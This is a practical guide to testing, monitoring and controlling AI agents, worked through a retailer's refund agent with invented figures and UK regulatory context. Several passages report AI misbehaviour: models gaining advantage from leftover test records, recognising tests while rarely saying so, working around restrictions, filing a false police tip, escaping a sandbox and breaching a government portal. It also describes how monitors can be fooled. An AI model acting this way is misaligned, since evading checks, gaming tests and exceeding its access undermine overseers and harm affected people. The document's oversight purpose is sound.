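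An agent can pass or fail the second mark by chance. One with a true error rate of 2% would fail about 43% of the time, and one with a 4% rate would pass about 14% of the time. Repeating the same 120 cases would show how consistently the agent handles them, but not how it handles other requests. A test of this size can rule out a bad agent, but the retailer needs more real cases to confirm that an agent is good.

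Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent should reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it leaves its test environment. Specialists do not agree on how much evidence is enough. Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that participants in a workshop poll expected this question to cause the most disagreement among firms, regulators and academics. The Alan Turing Institute and the FCA held the workshop in April 2026 for more than 30 leaders from banks, regulators and other financial institutions.

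### Running the agent on copied data and beside staff

The first tests should use a copy of the order system, with masked customer details, no live payments and an email system that cannot reach customers. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) shows why this isolation matters by describing an incident in which agents with unrestricted internet access acted against real people in a few runs. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. A refund test is much less dangerous, but an agent with access to the live email system could still email 200 real customers about old claims.

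The retailer also needs to restore the copy after every run. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left over from earlier attempts.

Next, the retailer can run the agent alongside its clerks. Both receive the same new requests, but the agent only records what it would do, and the clerks settle the cases without seeing its answers. Suppose they handle 1,000 requests this way and disagree on 45. A supervisor spends ten minutes on each disagreement, at a total cost of £180, and finds that the agent was wrong in 18 and the clerk in 27. The retailer can then compare the agent's error rate (1.8%) with the clerks' (2.7%), though neither rate includes cases in which both made the same mistake.

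The agent also cannot ask a customer for a photograph in this trial, so the trial does not test how it handles the reply. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 requests would lead the agent to expose another customer's data.

After that, the retailer can let the agent settle 300 requests a month, each for less than £50. Staff should check every one before payment, which costs £600 a month. Software should choose the requests at random from those that qualify, because clerks might hand over the easy ones. If the agent keeps meeting its pass marks, the retailer can increase the number in stages and have staff check only a sample. The clerks need to stay available in case the retailer has to take the work back from the agent.

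### The FCA's AI Live Testing

Financial firms can run this kind of limited release through the FCA's AI Live Testing. They try AI services in real conditions with advice from the regulator and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. Firms volunteer and compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*, so those taking part are probably better prepared than most.

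The first group joined in October 2025 and consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* reports that their projects included tools for resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. The FCA (2026) then chose Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, again through Scottish Widows. This second group began testing in April 2026, and its projects include payments by agents.

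The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is little public evidence yet of how well the systems worked. Its October 2026 report on good and poor practice draws partly on the programme. Before the tests began, firms explained why they wanted help. Financial Institutions News reports that many had trial systems that worked technically but never reached customers, because the firms were unsure about regulation and short of skills. They also lacked guidance on how to measure qualities such as fairness and robustness.

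### Why a good test result can mislead

An agent may do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. The text used to train its model can include published tests, and its instructions can also contain answers. In December 2025, a Princeton University leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because the worked examples in its instructions included cases from the test, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. The retailer should keep its test cases private and out of the agent's prompt, and add new ones every month. If the agent does much better on old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones may have leaked.

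Tests are also often easier than real work. Many give the agent all the information it needs and a cooperative simulated customer. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), 16 models averaged 56% on customer support, the hardest area, about 21 percentage points below the next hardest. In Barres and colleagues' tests, agents passed 93% of checks on technical work but only 61% of those on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. A refund test that checks only amounts would not cover discretion or fairness. Participants at the Turing–FCA workshop thought the most underestimated risk was failures that appear only when an agent works with other live systems.

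Some models can detect that they are being tested and might behave better than they would in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a 2026 finding by the AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Testers reading the trace would therefore seldom find out that the model had detected the test.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, and it has less reason to do so in a refund test than in a test of dangerous abilities. The retailer can still make its tests harder to recognise by using real messages and realistic names instead of "Test Customer 1". The trial alongside staff also helps because its requests are real.

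### Repeating the tests after a change

The retailer should repeat its tests after any change to the model, prompt or tools, and also after a change to the returns policy or the layout of the order system. According to the UK Government's guidance, simpler agents are easier to update and less vulnerable to changes in the systems they rely on.

Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent already handles well and running it after every change. The pass rate should stay close to 100%, so a drop suggests that the change has broken something. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, which makes video editing software, takes less than six hours to replay tests based on real users' projects for each model change.

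The retailer should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version passes 188 of the 200 cases and the new one passes 190. That gain of two could mean the new version fixed nine cases and broke seven. If one of the seven involves a customer with a safety note, the retailer should not release the new version.

A single failure might be chance, so repeated runs help here as well. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses statistical tests on repeated runs to detect which tasks have become more or less reliable. If the agent used to succeed in all eight attempts at a case and now succeeds in three, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an agent that still had a 90% success rate would do that badly in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of eight attempts.

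Repeating all 1,600 runs costs £160, and having staff read 40 failures adds £80, for a total of £240. If a faulty update doubled the agent's error rate, the retailer would lose another £8,000 a month, or about £267 a day. Keeping such an update from customers for one day would therefore save more than the tests cost.

### Testing an agent bought from a supplier

A customer that cannot see a supplier's model can still give the agent test cases and examine its outputs. Participants at the Turing–FCA workshop said that firms may be limited to this kind of test when the supplier controls the agent's steps. The retailer can also gather evidence from its own systems. Its order system can log every record the agent requests, and its payment and email systems can log the payments it makes and the emails it sends. These logs show much of what the agent did, even if the supplier withholds the trace,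 but not why the agent did it or what instructions the supplier's prompt contained.

The retailer should agree the rest of what it needs before it signs a contract.

| What to ask the supplier for | What it allows the retailer to do |
|---|---|
| A test account with no live payments | Run its 200 cases before buying and after each change |
| Traces that it can download and keep | Score the whole route and investigate complaints |
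| The supplier's test results, with sample cases | Judge whether those tests resemble refund work |
| Notice of changes to the model, prompt or tools | Test the new version before customers meet it |
| The option to stay on the old version for a time | Keep the agent working if the new version fails |
| A ban on training with its test cases | Keep its tests useful |

If the supplier gives notice of a new model, the retailer can run its full set of test cases on it and then try it briefly alongside staff. If the new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the retailer can have its clerks process refunds again or limit the agent to the requests it still handles reliably.

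Suppliers may also change a model without telling anyone. The retailer could run 50 of its test cases every day for £5. If an update broke 5% of the kinds of request, there would be a 92% chance that the 50 cases included at least one broken kind. Staff could then repeat any failed case eight times to see whether it had failed by chance.

A small retailer may not be able to negotiate these terms. Even at the workshop, which large banks attended, participants said firms may have limited information about external models and limited leverage over suppliers. A retailer that gets neither traces nor notice of changes can still run the daily test if it has a test account. Without one, it should allow the agent only small refunds and have staff check more of them.

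## Monitoring agents while they work

Monitoring means watching an AI agent's live behaviour to detect, stop and learn from failures. It covers requests that nobody thought to test and faults that begin months after release. Dataiku's poll of CIOs found that few organisations can watch every agent in real time. Most do not need to, but they do need to learn of a serious failure soon enough to limit the harm. That depends on what they record, which events raise an alert and who can act on it.

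### What to record

A trace should let someone who was not there reconstruct a case. The table applies this to the kettle refund in which the agent copied another customer's address into its email.

| What the trace records | What it could reveal in the kettle case |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity and the versions of its model, prompt and tools | Whether the mistake followed a recent update |
| Everything the agent read, with the source | That it opened a second customer's record |
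| Each tool call and the system's response | That the payment system confirmed a £35 refund |
| Requests that a system refused | That the agent had already tried to open other records |
| Any approval, and what the approver's screen displayed | Whether a clerk could have noticed the address |
| The output and the time of every step | When the email left |

Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. This reasoning is worth keeping because it can suggest where to look, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

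The retailer should also keep the logs of its order, payment and email systems, and label each entry with the case number used in the trace. If the agent falsely records that it has seen a photograph, it cannot change the order system's record that the file was never opened. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet during a cyber security test and exploited weaknesses in the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Either company's logs alone would probably have shown only part of the models' route.

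### Fixed rules, statistical warnings and AI monitors

A fixed rule raises an alert when a specified event occurs, such as the agent requesting a second customer's record or making 30 tool calls on a case that normally takes seven. Ordinary software can apply the rule before the action takes effect. Fixed rules are cheap and predictable, but they catch only problems that somebody foresaw.

A statistical warning goes off when the agent's recent behaviour differs too much from its usual behaviour. The retailer could track the average refund, the share of cases the agent passes to staff, the number of records it opens per case and the share of customers who write back to complain. The retailer can't track the true error rate this way, because measuring it requires checking cases.

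The retailer handles about 333 requests a day. If 5% of customers normally write back to complain, it should expect about 17 complaints a day. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies by chance, is √(333 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4. A common convention is to set the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here is 29 complaints in a day. Chance alone would set it off about once a year.

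If a faulty update doubled the complaint rate to 10%, the alarm would go off on about four days in five. If the rate rose only to 6.5%, the alarm would go off on about one day in 15. Weekly totals are better at detecting small changes and would trigger an alarm in about three weeks out of five, but the retailer would have to wait for the week to end. It should also compare each week with the period just after release, because an agent that got slightly worse every month might never trigger a warning if each month were compared only with the one before.

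The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the July 2026 Mills Review by the FCA, a UK financial regulator, points to a shift from checking models at launch towards monitoring them live. The review mentions model drift (a gradual change in behaviour), declining performance and unusual results. One reason for the shift is that AI models may update continuously, unlike the models financial firms have traditionally used.

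An AI monitor is a second AI model that checks the agent's traces for problems. It can detect errors in meaning that ordinary software would miss, such as an email that misstates the returns policy. However, the monitor reads the same customer messages as the agent, so an instruction hidden in one of them could mislead both.

| Method | What it would catch in refund work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
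| Fixed rule | A second refund on the same order | A false statement in an email |
| Statistical warning | A jump in complaints after an update | One leaked address |
| AI monitor | An email that contradicts the trace | Failures it misreads or was not asked to look for |

### How accurate AI monitors are

The measured share of problems that AI reviewers catch varies widely with the task. Anthropic's automated check, which judged one action at a time, blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. In the recent CoworkerBench tests, most of the models that graded whole runs without a specific checklist missed more than half of the failures. If the retailer's monitor also missed more than half of data exposures, it would find fewer than five of the ten each month.

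The retailer should therefore give its monitor a specific question, such as "Does the email contain a name, address or order number that does not belong to this customer?" A clerk can quickly confirm the answer.

The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct also depends on how common failures are. In the CXBench study, 95% of the process failures that the AI judge reported were real. But agents had broken the required process in at least 55% of the runs, so even a fairly inaccurate judge would have been right most of the time when it reported a failure. The refund agent exposes another customer's data in only one case in 1,000, so a monitor that was just as good at distinguishing failures from normal cases would raise a much higher proportion of false alerts.

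The retailer can test its monitor by adding exposures to copies of 100 old traces. If the monitor flags 90 of them, the Wilson formula gives a detection rate between about 83% and 94%. The retailer can measure false alarms by running the monitor on 1,000 traces that staff have found harmless. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so the retailer should repeat both tests whenever it changes the agent's model.

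### The false alarm problem

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the ten monthly exposures and 5% of the other 9,990 cases. It would then raise 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so about one alert in 57 would be correct.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is:

r × d ÷ [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

Here r is the share of cases with an exposure (0.1%), d is the detection rate (90%) and f is the false alarm rate (5%). About 1.8% of alerts would be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 cases without an exposure.

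Reviewing the 509 alerts each month, at £2 and five minutes each, would cost £1,018 and take about 42 hours. The clerk would read dozens of harmless cases for every exposure, which makes the exposures easier to miss.

The same monitor would work much better on wrong refunds, because they are 20 times as common. If it flagged 90% of the 200 wrong refunds and 5% of the 9,800 correct ones, it would raise 670 alerts, of which 180 would be real. Reading all the alerts would cost £1,340 and could save £7,200 if the retailer held the payments until staff had checked them. An organisation can therefore learn little from a monitor's accuracy figures until it knows how often the problem occurs.

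A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose another monitor reads the 509 flagged cases, again catching 90% of real exposures and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless cases. About 33 alerts would reach staff, including 8 of the 10 exposures. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but two similar models reading the same trace would probably make the same mistakes. If the second monitor cleared only half the false alarms, staff would still have 258 alerts to read.

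The retailer could instead use a narrower rule, under which software flags a case only if the agent's email contains a detail from another customer's record. Suppose this rule catches seven exposures and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound cases.

| Method | Alerts a month | Exposures found | Staff cost | Staff cost per exposure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad monitor | 509 | 9 | £1,018 | £113 |
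| Broad monitor and an independent second check | 33 | 8 | £66 | £8 |
| Broad monitor and a second check that clears half the false alarms | 258 | 8 | £516 | £64 |
| Narrower rule | 57 | 7 | £114 | £16 |

The independent second check has the lowest cost per exposure, but it misses about one exposure a month that the broad monitor had found. Having staff read all 509 alerts would catch that exposure but add about £950 to the monthly cost. This might be worthwhile only for accounts with a safety note, so the retailer could send every alert on those accounts straight to staff and use the second check for the rest.

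These methods would find a leaked phone number or details of an illness as well as an address. The rule described earlier, which holds emails containing an unexpected address, costs £400 a month. It finds all ten exposures in the example only because they all involve addresses.

### Who investigates an alert

An alert sent to a shared inbox at 2 a.m. may go unread until somebody happens to check it. Each kind of alert needs a named person to handle it and, if the harm could spread quickly, an automatic response as well.

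| Alert | Automatic response | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| An email contains another customer's details | Hold the email | A clerk, who tells the data protection lead if the alert is real |
| The day's refunds reach the £20,000 limit | Pause all payments | The finance manager and an engineer |
| The agent tries to contact an unknown website | Disable the agent's account | A security engineer |
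| Complaints rise above the alarm level | None | The agent's owner, on the next working day |

Paying someone £50 a night to be on call would cost about £1,500 a month, more than reading all the broad monitor's alerts. The retailer could avoid this cost by letting the software stop the agent overnight and having staff investigate in the morning, since customers can usually wait eight hours for a refund. An agent that helped hospital staff find beds could not stop for that long, so the hospital would need someone on duty.

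The investigator should first check whether the failure is still happening, then search the other traces for the same pattern. One leaked address may be an isolated mistake or the first visible case of a fault that has affected customers for weeks.

### Two incidents that came to light late

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic found when reviewing its evaluations and internal use of Claude. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little direct harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

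In most of the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A refused request followed by a different route to the same goal is therefore a good reason to raise an alert, and ordinary software can detect at least the refusal. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the review.

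In the other case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

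In both cases, the people affected could not investigate or protect themselves for months. Delay does more harm when a failure repeats. If the refund agent exposed 10 customers' data a month and the retailer took two months to notice, 20 customers would be affected before anyone could warn them. A customer hiding from a violent partner might need that warning within hours.

Under the UK GDPR, the retailer must tell the ICO about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers without undue delay. Even with better detection, the retailer is much more likely to meet the deadline if it has already decided who makes these judgements and has the traces to hand.

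### Stopping an agent and reversing its work

The surest way to stop an agent is to cut off its access in the systems it uses, so that the payment and email systems reject its payments and messages. The retailer should be able to do this for one case, one tool or the whole agent. If the problem is how the agent words its emails, for example, staff could block its messages and still complete the refunds it prepares.

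No one can stop a harmful action that takes only a moment, such as the deletion at PocketOS, but stopping the agent quickly can prevent further ones. eWEEK reports that in tests from 25 to 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, all within 10 of its 122 runs. If a monitor had halted each of those 10 runs after the first unsanctioned action, up to nine of the 19 would not have happened. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so such actions should be rarer in ordinary business use.

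An agent stopped halfway through its work may have paid a refund without recording it, so the clerk who takes over the case may pay the customer again. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper by the DFSA, Dubai's financial regulator, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. For the retailer, that would mean comparing the payment system's records with the order system's before anyone reopens a case.

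Suppose an engineer updates the returns policy at 9 a.m. on Monday and introduces an error that makes one refund in ten wrong. Staff notice at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, after 667 cases. They would then:

1. Block the agent's payments and emails.
2. Save the traces and logs before anything overwrites them.
3. Find every case that used the new policy page.
4. Cancel the wrong refunds that have not yet gone out, and decide whether to recover the rest.
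5. Correct the records and write to the affected customers.
6. Fix the page, repeat the tests and restart the agent on a small number of cases.

If the retailer holds every refund for a day, it can cancel about 33 of the wrong refunds, but it will already have paid another 33, worth about £1,300. Detailed records make a failure easier to find and cheaper to repair. Checking all 667 cases would cost £1,334, but if the traces show that only 80 cases used the faulty paragraph, staff can check those for £160.

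The retailer should practise all these steps, including blocking payments, before it needs them. More than one engineer should know how to use the stop button, so that someone can still stop the agent when one of them is away.

### What monitoring costs, and the data it collects

Storage is usually the smallest cost. If each case produces 0.2 MB of text and a 3 MB photograph, a year of traces takes up about 384 GB. Storing them would cost less than £8 a month at an invented price of 2p per gigabyte a month. Running an AI monitor on every trace would cost £200 a month at 2p each. The staff who read its alerts could easily cost more than the monitor.

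Monitoring can also delay customers. If the retailer holds every case that the broad monitor flags, about 500 customers a month will wait for a refund or reply because of a false alarm. It could hold only cases that involve a large payment or private information, and let the rest go ahead while staff investigate.

Storing the traces creates another risk. The retailer limited the agent to one customer's order at a time, but a year of traces would put 120,000 cases in one place, including customers' messages, photographs and perhaps accounts of their illnesses. Someone who broke into the system holding them could take far more data than the agent can access at any one time. If an outside company supplies the AI monitor, that company may receive the same data.

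The retailer can reduce this risk by masking payment details and addresses before it stores a trace, and by letting only investigators open the full version. An investigator may need a masked address to find out who was affected, so the retailer could keep a separate, encrypted copy that takes two people to unlock.

Deleting traces sooner also reduces the risk, but the Philadelphia case is a warning against deleting them too soon. A retailer that kept traces for only 30 days would have none to examine if it discovered a failure two months after it happened. It might instead keep full traces for six months and then only the case number, the versions used, the actions taken and the result. It would need to keep records of cases involving a complaint for longer.

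### What the FCA found in financial firms

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms, discussions with the industry and testing programmes. The examples cover the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running through disruption). Firms had struggled to apply existing rules to AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA does not plan to write AI-specific rules.

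The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a press alert carried in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026). These failings make each other worse. For example, a lender might have software that detects a sudden rise in refused loans but no one responsible for finding out why. The finding fits the regulators' earlier survey, in which far more firms had AI policies than ongoing monitoring.

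Lawyers expect the FCA to act on what it found. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator detected failings at more than 200 firms. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready that they meet its expectations. Law firms have a reason to stress the danger because they sell this kind of help. Still, a firm without traces would find it hard to show how its agent had treated a particular customer.

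WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) warns that a firm using a third party's model risks enforcement if it cannot show how it tested, validated or oversaw that model. The law firm also interprets the FCA's position to mean that poor data is a customer treatment issue as well as a technical one. A firm using an agent is expected to notice if the data the agent relies on goes out of date.

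The FCA followed its October examples with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. The page sets out expectations for financial firms, and for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. The FCA is adopting agents too, and described itself as becoming an "agentic regulator" in a speech accompanying the October examples, so it will face some of the same monitoring problems as the firms it supervises.

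### Reporting incidents under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025 to better protect services such as energy, water, transport and health care. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the Bill would also extend regulation to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary online retailer, but it might cover the company that runs the retailer's IT.

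The UK government's factsheet *Incident reporting* sets out two stages of reporting. An organisation would have to send its regulator a short notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, and make sure the NCSC also sees it. A fuller report would follow within 72 hours. The reports are meant to help regulators and government experts support the victim and warn others who might face the same attack.

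These duties cover incidents in general, so they would still apply if an AI agent, rather than a hacker, caused the incident. If an agent at a water company disabled the alarms on a pumping station at 2 a.m. on Monday and an engineer noticed at 9 a.m., the company would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to notify the regulator and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send the full report. It might have to report even if the water supply had continued normally, because the Bill also covers near misses and incidents capable of causing harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. An agent's rude email to a customer would probably not count, since it would not threaten the company's systems.

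The 24 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so a water company that failed to notice the disabled alarms for two months could still report on time. The Bill's deadlines would do more to prevent late reporting than late detection, and a company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report. To correct that, regulators would have to assess the quality of the monitoring.

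Even if the Bill passes, many of its main reforms cannot take effect until ministers make secondary legislation using powers in the Act, as Travers Smith points out. In the meantime, organisations that expect to be covered can check whether they could produce a full report on an agent's actions within 72 hours, since that will depend on traces they need to be storing already.

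## Choosing and combining controls for a task

Organisations can choose controls for an AI agent by considering how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how sensitive the data is, and how many cases the task involves. A company may need different sets of controls for the same software if one team uses it to summarise documents and another uses it to help decide who gets credit.

### From the task to its controls

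Each feature mainly affects a different part of the choice.

| Feature | What it mainly decides |
|---|---|
| How sensitive the data is | What the agent can open, and what the organisation keeps in its traces |
| Whether anyone can undo an error | Whether a control has to act before the agent does |
| How bad an error is | How much a check on each case is worth |
| How many cases there are | What share people check, and how much engineers automate |

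Restricting data access comes first because the limits apply to every case and leave less for the other controls to catch. The organisation can then list the actions the agent is still able to take, identify those that nobody could undo, and forbid them, delay them or require approval. It can leave most other mistakes to be caught when the output is checked.

A check pays for itself if:

chance of an error × loss × share of errors that checkers catch > cost of the check

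The refund agent gets 4% of refunds above £150 wrong, with an average loss of £220 per mistake. If checkers catch 70% of these mistakes, each £2 check prevents an average loss of £6.16. Checking a smaller refund prevents an average loss of only about 27p, so those checks are worth making only to measure the error rate.

When a harm has no agreed price, the retailer can instead decide how many cases it would tolerate in a year. It might accept a dozen stray order numbers but no case in which the agent reveals where a customer with a safety note lives. It would then keep staff approval on accounts with safety notes even if the calculation favoured removing it.

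The number of cases matters most for controls that cost a lot to set up. Suppose engineers charge £3,000 to build a rule that saves 50p a case. The rule pays for itself after 6,000 cases, which takes 18 days at 10,000 cases a month and ten years at 50 a month. When a task has few cases, having someone check them all is often cheaper.

The law sometimes requires controls regardless of this calculation. For example, a lender that makes significant decisions about people solely by automated means must provide the legal safeguards, even if its errors cost little.

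### Three tasks compared

Suppose the retailer uses agents to summarise internal documents, settle refunds and recommend whether to let customers buy on credit. The figures are invented.

| | Summarising documents | Settling refunds | Recommending loan decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious error | A manager relies on a wrong figure | A stranger receives a customer's address | Someone gets a debt she cannot repay |
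| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | Some refunds, but no emails | Only partly |
| Access allowed | Read-only, and only what the person asking can open | One customer's order, with masked details | One application and credit report |
| Actions gated | None | Refunds above £150, and access to accounts with a safety note | Every decision |
| Outputs checked | 50 (2.5%) | 500 large refunds and 200 others (7%) | All, with 50 checked twice |
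| Monitoring | Alerts when the agent tries to open a closed folder | Limits on payments, complaint totals, and AI monitors that read every email | Reviewers' changes, refusals by customer group, missed payments |

The summarising agent needs few controls because it cannot pay anyone or send anything. It works with the permissions of the person asking, so it cannot show a clerk pay records that she has no right to open. The retailer also blocks outside links and images in the agent's answers, because Copilot could have leaked data through them.

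The reader of a summary has the original document and can look up any figure before relying on it. Comparing a summary with its source takes ten minutes and costs £4, so 50 checks a month cost £200. If the 150 checks made over three months reveal no serious errors, the rule of three puts the serious error rate below 2%. Checking all 2,000 summaries would cost £8,000 and use up much of the time they saved.

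These light controls are unsuitable when somebody uses a summary for a more serious purpose. If directors plan to close a warehouse based on a summary, a person should check every figure in it against the source.

Refunds need more controls because the agent takes action itself. Staff approve the large refunds, where mistakes cost most, and check a sample of the small ones. Emails can't be recalled once sent, so the monitors have to check each one beforehand.

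For loans, the retailer lets the agent make recommendations only. The agent cannot release money or write to applicants, and applications that mention health go straight to staff. The FCA's Mills Review describes a range of roles that people and AI can take. The agent's role here resembles the "consultant" in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, where AI compares options and makes a recommendation.

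A trained member of staff decides every application, at a cost of £8 each, or £8,000 a month. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends refusing 30 people and wrongly recommends lending to another 20, and each wrong loan would lose the retailer £500 on average. If staff catch 70% of both kinds of error, they prevent £7,000 of losses and correct 21 wrong refusals.

Reviewers may come to agree with the agent out of habit. They should be changing about 35 recommendations a month, so if they change only five, either the agent has improved or they have stopped looking closely. To find out which, a colleague can decide 50 of the cases again each month without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first decision. This adds £400, bringing the total to £8,400. Subtracting the £7,000 leaves £1,400, or about £67 for each wrong refusal the retailer corrects.

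### What two controls stop together

Suppose the access limits on the refund agent would stop 80% of its ten monthly data exposures, rather than all ten as assumed earlier, because the software might sometimes release the wrong order. Suppose also that a monitor which holds suspicious emails for staff would stop 90% on its own.

If the two controls fail independently, the access limits let two exposures through and the monitor misses a tenth of those:

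10 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 a month

That is one exposure every five months on average. The chance of at least one in a year is still about 91%.

If the controls fail on the same cases, the one exposure the monitor misses is among the two that get past the access limits. One exposure a month then remains, five times as many as if the controls failed independently.

The monitor's 90% detection rate applies to all ten exposures, but the retailer needs to know the rate for those the access limits miss. To estimate it, the retailer could plant 100 exposures in copies of old cases. If 20 get past the access limits and the monitor flags 14 of them, its detection rate on those is 70%, and about 0.6 exposures a month remain. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0 a month.

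Adding one control also changes the value of the next. With the access limits in place, the monitor still raises about 500 false alerts a month, but only one alert in 280 is real, compared with one in 57 before. Having staff read every alert costs about £1,000 a month. An independent second monitor would cut the alerts that reach staff to about 27 but leave 0.38 exposures a month instead of 0.2. Reading every alert therefore costs about £5,200 for each extra exposure it stops, compared with about £1,050 without the access limits. The retailer should choose the second monitor, except for accounts with a safety note.

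### Why controls fail on the same cases

If one company supplies both the agent and the monitor, a faulty update can affect both at once. The DRCF warns that organisations could become tied to a single provider as agents become embedded in their work, which would make it harder to buy the monitor elsewhere.

Two products from different suppliers may still run on the same model, and so misread the same message.

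Controls can also share a false assumption. Suppose a clerk once merged the accounts of two customers with the same surname. The agent's credential opens the merged record, so the agent sees both customers' details. The monitor compares the agent's email with the same record and finds that everything matches. Both controls have worked as designed, and a different model would not have helped. A check against a separate source, such as the courier's record of who lives at each address, might have caught the mistake.

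People can introduce the same weakness. If the engineer who writes the access rules also writes the tests, she will probably forget the same cases both times. A clerk who handles family accounts every day would be better placed to suggest test cases.

Failures can also happen at several companies at once. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations of when AI agents in financial markets might behave alike and make a crisis worse. A retailer cannot prevent that, but it can ask whether its backup supplier depends on the same model or cloud provider as its main one.

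### The monthly cost of the refund controls

The table adds up the controls for refunds. It assumes that failures are independent and that the retailer changes the agent once a month.

| Control | Monthly cost | Monthly benefit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits, including approval for sensitive accounts | £1,500 | 8 exposures prevented | The limits stop 80% |
| Approval of 500 refunds above £150 | £1,000 | £3,080 saved | Staff catch 70% of mistakes |
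| Checks on 200 smaller refunds | £400 | About £50 saved | Staff check before payment and catch 70% |
| Two AI monitors, their alerts and storage | £272 | 1.6 exposures prevented | Each monitor catches 90% |
| Repeated tests | £240 | Not counted | One set of tests a month |
| Total | £3,412 | About £3,130 saved and 9.6 exposures prevented | |

The controls cost about £280 more than they save on refunds, or roughly £30 for each exposure they prevent. Setting up the access limits and test cases costs another £15,200. Spreading that over three years raises the cost per exposure prevented to about £73, still far below the £1,200 for checking every case.

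The retailer would still lose about £4,870 a month to wrong refunds, mostly small ones that cost more to check than the checks would save.

The cost per exposure prevented depends heavily on how attentive the staff are. If they caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it would be about £290. Shared failures affect it much less. In the worst case they would raise it from £30 to about £35 before setup, but 1.9 exposures a month would remain instead of 0.4. A manager who looked only at cost per exposure could easily miss that increase.

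Controls on refunds cost about 34p a case, compared with 10p for checking summaries and £8.40 for reviewing loan recommendations.

### Who should own these choices

Someone has to decide whether £150 is the right threshold for approval and whether 0.4 exposures a month is tolerable. Engineers can estimate the effect of each setting, but neither they nor the supplier should decide how much harm to customers the retailer will accept. The head of customer service could be responsible for the refund thresholds and the data protection lead for the access limits, with one executive accountable for how these controls work together.

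Each owner should record the assumptions behind a choice and what would lead them to reconsider it. For example, they might reconsider the £150 threshold if the 200 checks on smaller refunds in a month find more than eight errors, about twice the expected number.

In financial firms, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime already makes named people accountable for defined areas of the business, and they must be able to show that they took reasonable steps. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has never required them to do every task personally. A senior manager at a lender can therefore let an agent recommend decisions, but she needs evidence of how she oversaw it.

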